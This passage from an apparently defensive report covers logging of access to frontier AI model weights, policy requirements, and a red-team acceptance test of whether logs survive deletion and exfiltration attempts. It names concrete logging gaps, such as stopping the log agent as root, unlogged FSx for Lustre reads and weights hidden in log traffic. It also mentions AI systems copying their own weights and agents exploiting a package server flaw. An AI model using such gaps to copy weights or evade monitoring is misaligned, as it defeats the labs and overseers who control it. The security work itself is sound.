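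That limit would create a problem for central logging. To make stealing a copy of its 2 TB model take at least a year, the example lab would have to cap all outgoing data at about 63 kilobytes per second. The lab's weight-read logs come to 48 to 95 GB a day after compression, which is 9 to 17 times what that cap allows. The lab would have to keep the full archive inside the enclave or send out only hashes and summaries. It would also have to watch for a thief hiding weights in the log traffic.

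The example lab couldn't reach SL5 on a public cloud in any case, because the draft prohibits all external network connections. The draft also has no measures aimed specifically at AI systems that try to copy their own weights, though Thiergart and colleagues expect to add some.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends security levels to the techniques behind a model. A person can explain some of these techniques in a short conversation, so even a perfect log of file reads would not show every leak of valuable research.

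### Laws and company commitments

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but it comes closest to requiring logs of access to weights. Its security measures for the most capable models include a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and monitoring of access to those devices, with alerts when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device. A signatory can use other measures that achieve the same aim. Under the code, developers decide where to keep the records and who may delete them.

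California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer, but doesn't specifically require logging. The law counts theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone. New York's RAISE Act calls for written safety plans that cover cybersecurity, and it also leaves the choice of logs to the developer.

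Some labs' own plans go further. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of keeping comprehensive, centralized records of its critical AI development work and using AI to search them for insider threats, including threats from AI systems. It called this a public goal rather than a binding commitment. In 2025 it had announced two-person authorization for access to model weights. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security levels based on RAND's as its models become more capable, but outsiders can't tell from a recommended level which logs exist.

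These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't show whether an administrator could delete a record. The SL5 draft's acknowledgments list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but that doesn't mean either company has adopted the draft.

Audits don't always show whether logging works. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* has auditors check for policies on matters such as audit logging in cloud machine-learning systems, but a lab could have an excellent policy and an audit trail that has stopped working.

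### An acceptance test

A lab has to attack its logging to find out whether the logging works. NIST's penetration testing control, CA-8, calls for written rules that everyone agrees to beforehand, and one of its enhancements calls for independent testers. The example lab could hire an outside team or use engineers who don't run the logging. One senior person should know the schedule so they can tell the test from a real intrusion.

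The time limits below are suggestions for the example lab.

| Test | Pass conditions |
|---|---|
| Try to stop logging as an administrator of the training account | AWS refuses every attempt; each attempt appears in the archive within 20 minutes; an alert reaches two people; the regular test reads show no gap |
| Try to delete a locked log as an archive administrator | The original version survives and its hash still matches the digest; an alert reaches two people |
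| Create a new account | Its first record reaches the archive within an hour; the account can't read weights before then |
| Read marked test files by every route | Investigators find every read, with the right file, session and time; refused reads also leave a record |
| Rebuild a staged copy | Within four hours, investigators identify the session, machine, files, amount and destination, without accusing the wrong person |

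### Trying to stop or delete the logs

For the first test, the tester signs in to the training account and calls `StopLogging`, `DeleteTrail`, `UpdateTrail` and `PutEventSelectors` on the organization trail. The tester should check that each error is a permission denial, because a misspelt trail name also produces an error.

The tester then tries to delete a flow log, a log group and a subscription, and to shorten a retention period. These attempts are safer on spare copies, because they would succeed if a policy were missing. For the same reason, the tester should call `LeaveOrganization` only from a disposable account.

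A tester with root on a training machine can stop the logging program. No AWS policy can prevent that, so this test passes only if records that have already left the machine survive and somebody gets an alert within a few minutes that the machine has stopped sending logs.

A management account administrator can stop the organization trail, so the lab has to stop it as a test and check whether the second trail records the call and whether the alert still arrives. The lab should block reads of the weights for the few minutes the test takes.

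The deletion test uses a log file that the second archive already has, so a copy survives if the lock fails. The tester first deletes the file without specifying a version, which should add only a delete marker. They then try to delete the original version with the header that bypasses governance mode, and try to shorten its retention period. Both attempts should fail, even for the account's root user. Afterwards, an investigator retrieves the original version and compares its hash with the one in CloudTrail's digest.

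The tester should also try to schedule an encryption key for deletion. They should use a spare key under the same policies, because a successful attempt on the real key would interrupt logging.

### Timing a new account

The tester creates an account through the lab's normal process and makes a harmless API call every minute in two Regions. The archive should soon contain a folder for the account.

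The time of the first archived record isn't enough to pass the test, because the archive may be missing earlier calls. The tester can check for these by comparing the archive with AWS's event history in the new account. If the history lists a bucket creation at 10:04 and the archive starts at 10:19, the archive is missing at least the account's first 15 minutes of activity after that creation. The lab can either shorten that gap or block new accounts from accessing the weights until their records reach the archive.

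This comparison covers only management events. To test data events, the tester also has to read a file in a new bucket whose name starts with `lab-weights-`.

### Reading marked files by every route

The marked files should contain random numbers but otherwise resemble real checkpoint files, with similar names and the same bucket and encryption key. If a file were called `logging-test`, somebody could easily exclude it from a trail by mistake, or make sure that only its records arrive.

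Each route needs its own file, so that the record of one read can't be mistaken for the record of another. The routes should include an ordinary download, a copy within S3, a pre-signed link, a disk snapshot, the shared file system and a shell in a training job. The tester might prepare 20 files, read 14 of them and leave six untouched. The tester writes down the time, session, machine and number of bytes for each read, but gives the investigators only the 20 file names.

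To pass, the investigators have to find all 14 reads and report none for the other six files. They also fail if they report a read under the wrong name, because the same mistake after a real theft would lead the lab to question the wrong person.

The test should include some reads that fail. For example, if the lab refuses requests from outside its network, the tester sends one and checks that the refusal was logged. If the private network endpoint blocks an upload, the record should appear in the network activity events.

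The first test failure will probably come from opening a file on FSx for Lustre, because AWS's own logs don't record that action. Leaving it out of the test would only hide the gap. Once the test fails, the lab has to add auditing on the training machines, keep weights off that file system, or have a named person accept the gap in writing.

### Rebuilding a staged copy

The last test checks the investigators as well as the logs. A researcher volunteers their credentials, and the tester uses them at an unannounced time to send a fake 2 TB checkpoint to a server that the lab controls. At the lab's limit of 1 gigabit per second, the copy takes about four and a half hours. The fake checkpoint should be full size because a small file might never trigger the traffic alarm.

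The investigators have four hours, starting when the alarm goes off. They get no information beyond the alarm, and they may not ask the tester what happened. If the alarm never goes off, the lab fails, even if the investigators could have traced the copy later.

The volunteer's name will appear throughout the records, but the volunteer didn't make the copy. A report therefore fails if it names the volunteer as the thief and passes if it says somebody used the volunteer's credentials.

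The lab can then repeat the exercise without the S3 data events or the records of key use. Unless other evidence identifies the data that left, the correct finding is "copying possible", and a team that reports "copying shown" fails the exercise.

### What a pass leaves untested

A pass doesn't show that the logs are complete. If a fault dropped one record in 100 at random, there would still be an 87 percent chance that all 14 marked reads appeared in the logs.

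The testers can also try only the routes they know about. Someone who discovers a flaw in the lab's internal package server, as OpenAI's agents did, may create a route the testers didn't know to try. The test doesn't cover two administrators working together or an intruder inside AWS either, unless the lab adds cases for them, and AWS is unlikely to let a customer test the intruder case.

The result also goes out of date, because an engineer could change the trail the next morning or a researcher could move weights to a new file system. The example lab should run the automated parts every week, repeat the relevant tests after any change to its logging or storage, and stage a full copy at least once a year with different investigators on duty.
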